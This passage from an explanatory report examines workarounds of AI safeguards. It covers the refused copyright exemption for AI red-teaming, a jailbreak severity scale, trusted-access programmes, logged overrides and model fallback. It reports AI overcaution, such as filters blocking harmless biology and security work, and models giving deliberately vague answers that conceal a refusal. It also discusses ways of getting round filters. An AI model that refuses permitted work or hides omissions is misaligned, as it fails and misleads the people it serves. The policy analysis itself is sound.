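Security researchers had to accept more conditions. The 1998 law already allowed some security testing, but only with the owner's authorization, and researchers said the risk of a lawsuit kept them from useful work. In 2015 the Librarian allowed them to break locks on consumer devices, voting machines and some medical devices to look for flaws in good faith. Other federal agencies were worried about the safety of cars and medical equipment, so most of the exemption took effect only after a year, and researchers had to work in a controlled setting designed to avoid harm. In 2018, once people had some experience with the exemption, the Librarian widened it by dropping the list of permitted devices and the requirement that the setting be "controlled".

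### The 2024 request for AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). Academic researchers supported the exemption and wanted it to cover other kinds of harmful output. Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher, appeared on their side at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). The Department of Justice and members of Congress also wrote in favour of protecting such research.

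The Librarian refused the request in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register found that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from the ban on breaking digital locks. A company that bans a researcher's account is enforcing its own terms of service, and a copyright exemption would not stop it. The request was not refused because the research was dangerous or unnecessary. Another government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had been willing to support an exemption. The Copyright Office's general counsel said that agency tends to consider policy, while her office considers what Section 1201 authorizes it to do.

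The refusal still clarified the law. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes three common research practices that the Copyright Office does not consider violations of Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests. The centre's account is favourable partly because a group it works with, the Hacking Policy Council, had asked for this clarification. The centre acknowledges that researchers did not get the legal protection they wanted. Other techniques may still violate Section 1201, and laws against computer misuse may apply even to these three.

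The researchers had shown a need to an institution that could not change the rule that blocked them. Only the AI companies could change their terms of service, and only Congress could require them to.

### The round now under way

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and announced on October 28, 2026 that the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the exemptions (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Gayed (2026) reports in an investment newsletter article, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, that the exemption for security research is among those she supports.

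Petitioners also sent 25 requests for new or wider exemptions. The Office has sorted the contested matters into ten classes, one of which would let people jailbreak smart televisions to remove software that recognizes what they are watching. Gayed names only some of the ten classes, and none of those concerns AI research. In the previous round, petitioners won all or part of the new or wider exemptions they sought in three of seven classes, according to the law firm Finnegan.

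The exemption in doubt allows hospitals and independent technicians to get past the locks on medical devices to repair them. The repair company Trimedx described a case in which it lacked the software keys for a repair and had to choose between the manufacturer's service "at inflated costs" and leaving the device broken. AdvaMed, a trade group for manufacturers, replied with sworn statements from device executives and argued that the software for servicing a machine is a separate product from the software that runs it, with its own locks and licences. The Register has not decided who is right. The Office thought the new evidence might cast doubt on the existing record, so it will hear the whole question again. Supporters must file their evidence by December 7, 2026 and opponents by February 22, 2027.

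The three-year term of a copyright exemption is an advantage here because the exemption lapses unless somebody asks for it again, which gives opponents regular opportunities to present evidence of harm. At NASA, by contrast, one accepted burn on a seal became the precedent for accepting the next.

The procedure also takes a lot of work. Weinberg (2026) writes in *Unbalanced Interests* that in 2023 and 2024 dozens of public interest organizations spent thousands of hours asking for permission to do things that were already legal, such as showing short film clips in media classes. People without an organization behind them are unlikely to take part, so the Office probably hears mostly from organized groups, much as an AI company hears mostly from its loudest users. A three-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI. Anthropic launched Fable 5, withdrew it, brought it back and rewrote its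 biology filter in under nine weeks.

### What led Anthropic to change its biology filter?

In August 2026, Anthropic released a new biology classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. By Anthropic's account, it had planned to narrow the filter from the start, though the change looks like a response to people repeatedly running into the old rule. The company says it deliberately began with a very broad filter so that it could release Fable 5 while working on a narrower one, and that it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Before retraining the classifier on the new rules, it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and those that could be used for good or harm.

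Anthropic does not mention workarounds or credit users' complaints with the change, though it invites more feedback. A company has little reason to announce that people who evaded its filter persuaded it to narrow the filter, so this silence is weak evidence that workarounds had no influence. But Anthropic could see the scale of the problem without complaints, by counting fallbacks. It probably relied mainly on its own measurements and on experts, though complaints may have made the work more urgent.

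The 85% figure is a limited measure of success because it covers all biology fallbacks, justified or not, and Anthropic did not publish a matching figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses.

The change mostly helped clinicians and people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". A biologist who wants to redesign a harmless protein therefore gained little. Her need is as real as a patient's, but a classifier can usually identify a question about a blood test as safe from its wording alone. To judge the biologist's request, Anthropic might need to know who she is. It therefore wants to serve her through trusted access, a scheme that gives verified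 users looser safeguards.

### Rating the harm of a jailbreak

After the government suspended Fable 5 over Amazon's bypass, Anthropic and several partner companies drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. Anthropic published the draft in July 2026. It covers only computer security and scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What assessors judge | What raises the score |
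|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The output would help even an expert |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | One technique works for many tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | The technique is already public |

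Assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think it understates the danger, for instance when the developer cannot fix the weakness soon, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

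Anthropic also published worked examples, which Mitchell (2026) describes in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack would get level 4, while a jailbreak that produces only a simple database attack found in common tutorials would get level 0.

In one example, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so the jailbreak would have helped an attacker a great deal and been rated as more severe. Today any scanner can detect the flaw, so the same jailbreak with the same output gives an attacker no advantage and is rated level 0.

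In the earlier formula, capability gain is part of *d*, the harm that a harmful request adds. Assessors can estimate capability gain without knowing how many people want the output or why. If jailbreaks of a block keep scoring level 0, the block probably protects very little, and the developer has good reason to consider removing it. Anthropic already reasons this way about software flaws. It wants Fable 5 to help find flaws that many other models can find, because defenders benefit and attackers gain little.

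By this standard, the bypass Amazon demonstrated would probably get level 0, since weaker public models found the same weaknesses. This result is convenient for Anthropic, which published the draft within days of Fable 5's return. If assessors judged the capability gain from the demonstration alone, they might overlook what else the method could unlock.

The moving baseline could also lead companies to weaken their safeguards in turn. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models get lower ratings because they gain an attacker less. Those companies could then loosen their rules, which would lower the baseline for the next decision. Each step would be reasonable, since there is little point in blocking what an attacker can get elsewhere. But standards could fall a long way without anyone deciding that the result was safe, much as they did with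 the shuttle's seals.

### Bug bounties and flaw reports

The scale gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it privately. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The same jailbreak can therefore rate lower, and do less harm, if its finder tells the developer first.

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws, through programmes called bug bounties. A company usually says in advance what researchers may test and promises not to sue those who stay within the limits. Anthropic now accepts reports of computer security jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes.

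Bounties provide one-sided evidence, though, because they pay people for showing that a safeguard let something through. A biologist who shows that a filter blocks harmless work has also found a flaw, but a jailbreak bounty wouldn't pay her for it. A developer that learned only from bounty hunters would learn far more about where to tighten its rules than about where to loosen them.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They argued that rules against misuse also deter independent researchers, who risk losing their accounts or being sued if they test a model's safeguards. They asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Since an attacker could claim to be a researcher, they suggested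 that companies let independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, or review suspensions through a transparent appeals process. Independent vetting would also make it harder for a company to give access only to researchers it likes.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer it might affect. Such a centre would address the failure that preceded the TWA crash, when one airline knew about a danger and another did not. It would be especially useful for jailbreaks, because the same technique often works on several companies' models.

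Wider programmes would also fill a gap in the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that existing protections mostly cover security research, which may not legally include testing a model for discrimination or inaccuracy.

Lawmakers could also judge researchers by what they do instead of what they intend. In July 2026 Latvia's Ministry of Defence published a draft law that would let people probe the computer systems of important service providers for weaknesses, but access data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery". The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes the text as protecting "outcomes, not intent". Investigators can check how much data someone copied far more easily than what they intended. For AI, a similar rule might protect someone who reports a jailbreak promptly and does not use or publish what it produced.

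### When a workaround is usable evidence

A workaround can help justify changing a rule if the people who control the rule see the workaround, can check its purpose, and separately assess the harm of allowing it, and if people can report it safely. Few workarounds of AI safeguards currently meet all these conditions.

The novelist's disguised request doesn't show the developer which rule to change, because the developer doesn't recognize it as a workaround. If he reported it, the developer could read the scene and judge whether a poisoner would learn anything from it, without having to take his word about its purpose. But he would be admitting that he had evaded a filter, and without a promise of protection he would be wise not to report it.

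The developer can see the request from the security tester who falsely says she has permission, but it can't see whether her claim is true. It could ask for a contract, but would have to keep checking afterwards. Copyright officials have had this problem with an exemption that lets university researchers break the digital locks on books and films to analyse them by computer, provided the university keeps the copies secure. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a publishers' association said it had written to ten institutions about their security and none had confirmed that safeguards were in place. Supporters of the exemption replied that the letters were unreasonable and that only copyright owners had a right to ask. The Register of Copyrights recommended giving trade associations that right too.

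The programmer who switches off an agent's permission prompts comes closest to meeting every condition. He uses a setting in the tool, so Anthropic can count how often people do this, and Anthropic does not punish them for it. It is usually clear that he wants to work without interruption. Anthropic also assessed the harm separately by testing its classifier and human reviewers on dangerous commands. The workaround was good evidence that the prompts were failing, but Anthropic needed those tests to judge whether the classifier would do better.

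## Which changes reduce workarounds without helping attackers?

Removing a filter ends the need to work around it, but it also lets attackers through. A better change would help many of the harmless users the filter blocks while giving attackers little they couldn't already get. Developers could replace flat refusals with better answers, verify users, let people override a block if the override is logged, or pass blocked requests to a weaker model. Nobody appears to have directly measured whether any of these reduces circumvention, so the case for each rests on indirect evidence.

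### Better answers in place of flat refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* tested how people react to different kinds of refusal. The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and each judged eight exchanges with a chatbot. Each exchange came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a book or might want to turn the jokes against particular groups, but the question was worded the same either way.

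The chatbot gave one of five kinds of reply: a one-sentence refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer of something related, general information without usable details, or a full answer. Participants liked full answers best, whatever their imagined motive. General information, which the researchers call partial compliance, came second. Compared with a full answer, it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a one-sentence refusal did. Giving a reason for a refusal also helped, mainly by making the chatbot seem more open.

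Participants in the experiment only gave ratings. They could not rephrase a question and try again, so the experiment does not show whether a gentler refusal would have stopped them from doing so. They were also playing a part, so they had no real work that depended on getting an answer.

The researchers defined partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and does not say that the model is refusing. So participants preferred a reply that concealed a refusal, much like the hidden safeguard for which Anthropic apologized in June 2026. A nurse who got such a reply about a painkiller might not realize that the model had left out the dangerous dose on purpose. A model could give the same general information and say what it was leaving out, but the experiment did not test this.

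The researchers also found that nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely used partial compliance. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last. The nine models are now old, and OpenAI changed its training soon afterwards.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it trained with a method it calls safe completion. Earlier models had learned to comply with or refuse a request depending on whether they judged it acceptable. The new training scores the answer instead. It penalizes unsafe content, more heavily when the possible harm is greater, and otherwise rewards the model for being useful, which can include declining one part of a request and helping with the rest. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that, in the company's tests of its own models, the method made them both safer and more helpful, especially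 on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and that the remaining mistakes were less serious.

Lying should be less rewarding when a model decides by what its answer would let someone do instead of by the user's apparent motive. Most of the hackers in the Talos logs claimed a good motive, and that claim can gain an attacker a lot if the model relies on it. An attacker might still combine several safe, general answers into something dangerous.

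The new training disadvantages people who need the details. A security tester can't check a repair with only a general description of the attack, though a novelist can write a good poisoning scene without a working recipe. The training also didn't end over-refusal at OpenAI. Its later model GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks in the protein-design test of May 2026, though a separate filter may have been responsible.

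### Trusted access for verified users

People who need details can sometimes get them by proving who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the computer security safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for approved users. The program has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
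| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

An individual needs a paid plan and a physical government ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization provides its registration details and declares that it has certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these controls include background checks on staff, and a testing firm must also prove its expertise, for instance with an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval,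 because the first covers only the firm's own systems.

OpenAI launched its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief US reported that it later expanded to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI now runs the scheme as Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorized attacks and vulnerability research.

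Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, a physical security key (a small device that proves who is signing in) and, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, a government identity check. They still face the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, because only Red loosens them. OpenAI does not offer the scheme in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks. The company also removed some Blue members' access after correcting a fault in its verification process, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

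Biologists have had to wait longer. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus models while the company worked with the US government on an access programme. Joining the computer security programme does not change the biology safeguards. Anthropic's help page for its Fable models, which now covers Fable 5.2, still advises against using them for professional biology research and says that details about eligibility will follow.

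### What independent developers object to

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a software engineer's account of deciding not to apply. He had asked Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he was responsible for. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The programme would have meant waiting several business days, giving up any exemption from data retention and showing a passport, and Anthropic might still have turned him down. He switched to GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model on European servers, which confirmed the flaw and helped him repair it. Criminals, he pointed out, don't apply for permission either.

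Some of these objections are weaker than they look. Anthropic's programme page listed a target of seven business days in an October version, but the target for individuals is now two. Organizations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it in the programme. His basic complaint is stronger. Anthropic says nobody needs verification to review code or patch known issues, yet the safeguard blocked him while he was doing roughly that, so he needed a more accurate filter rather than an identity check.

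His departure also shows why a fall in workarounds can mislead a developer. He didn't try to get around Anthropic's filter, so the company would have recorded one fewer person doing so. But he had moved his security work to a model whose use Anthropic cannot monitor, and an attacker could do the same.

Verification does not always stop users from searching for wording that works. In *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, a Russian report that draws on TechCrunch, Antipov (2026) describes security specialists who, even after approval, might get a detailed answer one day and a refusal of the same request the next. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, argued that such policies push law-abiding specialists toward Chinese open-weight models. Others hardly noticed the filters because they used AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar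 code. The report appeared in July, before Anthropic introduced its tiers, and does not estimate how common either experience was.

Confidentiality is a separate reason to stay away, and faster approval would not remove it. A flaw that nobody else knows about can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and a leak lets criminals use it before it is fixed. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security company Crowdfense, said his colleagues preferred to look for flaws with models on their own machines.

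### Why developers ask for so much

Anthropic keeps records of what programme members do so that it can detect misuse after approving them. An identity check shows who opened an account, but not who is using it today. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes attackers who used credentials stolen from business customers. The company says such attackers are hard to detect unless it can monitor traffic for unusual behaviour. The risk of theft also explains the programme's security keys and its rule that software access keys must expire within seven days, since a stolen account with loosened safeguards would be worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one.

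The scheme announced in that post tries to address the objection to data retention by storing the records in cloud systems that the customer controls. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the scheme reached public beta in November 2026. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 business customers, and it may do little for someone working alone.

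Checking identity documents against a selfie raises a different worry, because people cannot replace their faces after a leak. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* explains that the system turns the selfie into a template of the user's facial geometry and compares it with the document. Persona, an outside company, does this work. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal, but does not copy them. This limits how many companies hold the images, but users still have to trust both Persona and Anthropic.

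Anthropic may reject even an honest tester because of where she works or who her clients are. It considers whether a government could force an organization to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Trusted access probably makes lying harder, because applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence that Anthropic can check. But neither company appears to have published how many people it has approved or rejected, or how many approved users later misused their access. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how many harmless users the schemes serve for each attacker they let in.

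### Overriding a block on the record

Hospitals restrict who can open a patient's record, but a doctor in an emergency may need the record of someone who isn't her patient. Many hospital systems let her open it anyway and log what she did, so someone can review it later. This is usually called "breaking the glass", as with a fire alarm.

Røstad and Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006). They concluded that staff used exceptions to the normal access rules too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Many entries gave no reason or an uninformative one, and the log was too large to search realistically for misuse. A dishonest employee's activity could have gone unnoticed among colleagues' legitimate use.

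The logs do not show that most of these staff were misusing records. The normal access rules were probably too narrow for routine work, so staff used the exception instead. Røstad and Edsberg thought better-structured logs could help a hospital learn what access its staff needed. The override still failed as a safeguard because it depended on a review that nobody could carry out.

An AI developer could offer something similar. A user whose request is blocked would give a reason, agree to a possible review and get the answer. If reviewers checked a random 5% of these overrides, someone who misused the override once would have a 5% chance of being checked, and someone who misused it 20 times would have a 64% chance of having at least one of those requests checked (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reviewers would still have to recognize the misuse.

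Such a review might deter a fraudster who needs the model every day. It would do little to stop someone who wants instructions for a single attack, because he needs only one answer and will have it before the review happens. An override therefore makes sense only for requests where one answer given in error does limited harm.

The developer would also have to know who the user is, because an anonymous user who loses one account can open another. Overrides would have to stay rare, and a monthly limit per user would help. An accurate filter would help too, because people who are wrongly blocked every hour will soon type the same empty reason each time, as the Norwegian staff seem to have done.

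Parts of this already exist in the trusted access schemes. In OpenAI's coding app, approved users must turn on looser safeguards with a switch that is off by default. Anthropic's programme normally requires that people be able to review the requests its automated systems flag. Neither company's published rules require users to give a reason for each request. If approved users leave OpenAI's switch on all day, reviewers will learn as little from it as from the Norwegian exception.

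### Falling back to a weaker model

Falling back to another model requires no identity check or reviewer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that when Fable falls back to an Opus model, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback.

An attacker gains almost nothing from the switch itself, because anyone with access to Opus could have sent it the same request directly, and Opus has its own safeguards. Harmless users keep their conversation and usually get an answer. They also know which model wrote it, which a hidden safeguard would have concealed. How much they lose depends on the task. Some programmers may not mind the gap that Mercor measured between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but a biologist designing a new protein may need an ability that the weaker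 model lacks. The weaker model also sometimes refuses, as the engineer who switched to GLM complained.

Someone probing the safeguard can learn from the notice that an attempt failed, but they would learn the same from a flat refusal. The model name on the label is also a small clue to which classifier blocked the request, because Anthropic currently sends blocked computer security requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5.

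A more detailed reason for a block would help honest users. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text a user never typed may trigger a block. If the notice identified the passage, she could remove an irrelevant file or report the mistake. But an attacker could use the same information to learn which passages to disguise. Naming the general subject is a reasonable compromise, because an attacker already knows what he asked about.

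Anthropic also charges for certain blocked requests even when the model has produced no output, in order to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to requests blocked for biology, for copying a model by training on its outputs, or for building frontier AI models. These subjects had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, so relatively few harmless users should pay it. Blocked computer security requests, where mistakes are more common, are free if the block comes before any output. The charges would be a greater expense for someone running a large automated attack than for one patient person testing the safeguards.

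Another part of the same page may encourage workarounds. If a user switches back to Fable, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Anthropic says that editing the earlier message "often helps". A user who follows this advice may be removing an irrelevant passage or hiding her subject, and Anthropic's monitoring then has to distinguish her from an attacker who makes the same kind of edit.

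Anthropic could measure how well fallback works by counting how many users accept the Opus answer and how many reword the request and try Fable again. It does not appear to have published these counts. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports a drop in biology blocks, but the drop came from narrowing the classifier, so it is not evidence that fallback works.

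### Which remedy suits which request?

A better answer is enough to remove the novelist's need for a workaround, and a poisoner posing as a novelist gets only the same scene. Showing a passport would be more trouble for the novelist than the request is worth, so he would probably refuse.

The nurse needs an exact figure, so a general answer would not be enough. A suicidal person might ask the same question, and falling back to a weaker model would give little protection because it could also give the dangerous dose of a common painkiller. A logged override could suit the nurse if she used a hospital account, since the hospital knows who she is and could review what she asked.

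Trusted access best serves a security tester at an established firm. She needs working details, can prove that her job is real, and could harm enough people to justify the checks. A tester who works alone can qualify for defensive work but not for the break-in tests she is paid to do, because both companies reserve their offensive tiers for organizations. She could register a company and hire colleagues, use an open-weight model, or claim a permission she doesn't have.

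The biologist can use fallback for routine questions. For professional work that needs the strongest model, she has no good option until Anthropic opens its programme, and even then she may not qualify. Loosening the rule for everyone would be hard to justify where one dangerous answer could contribute to a great many deaths, so some harmless research will stay blocked.

The four remedies do little to reduce workarounds by hobbyists. Hobbyists want to find out whether they can beat the filter, and they can't learn that from a polite refusal or a good answer from Opus.
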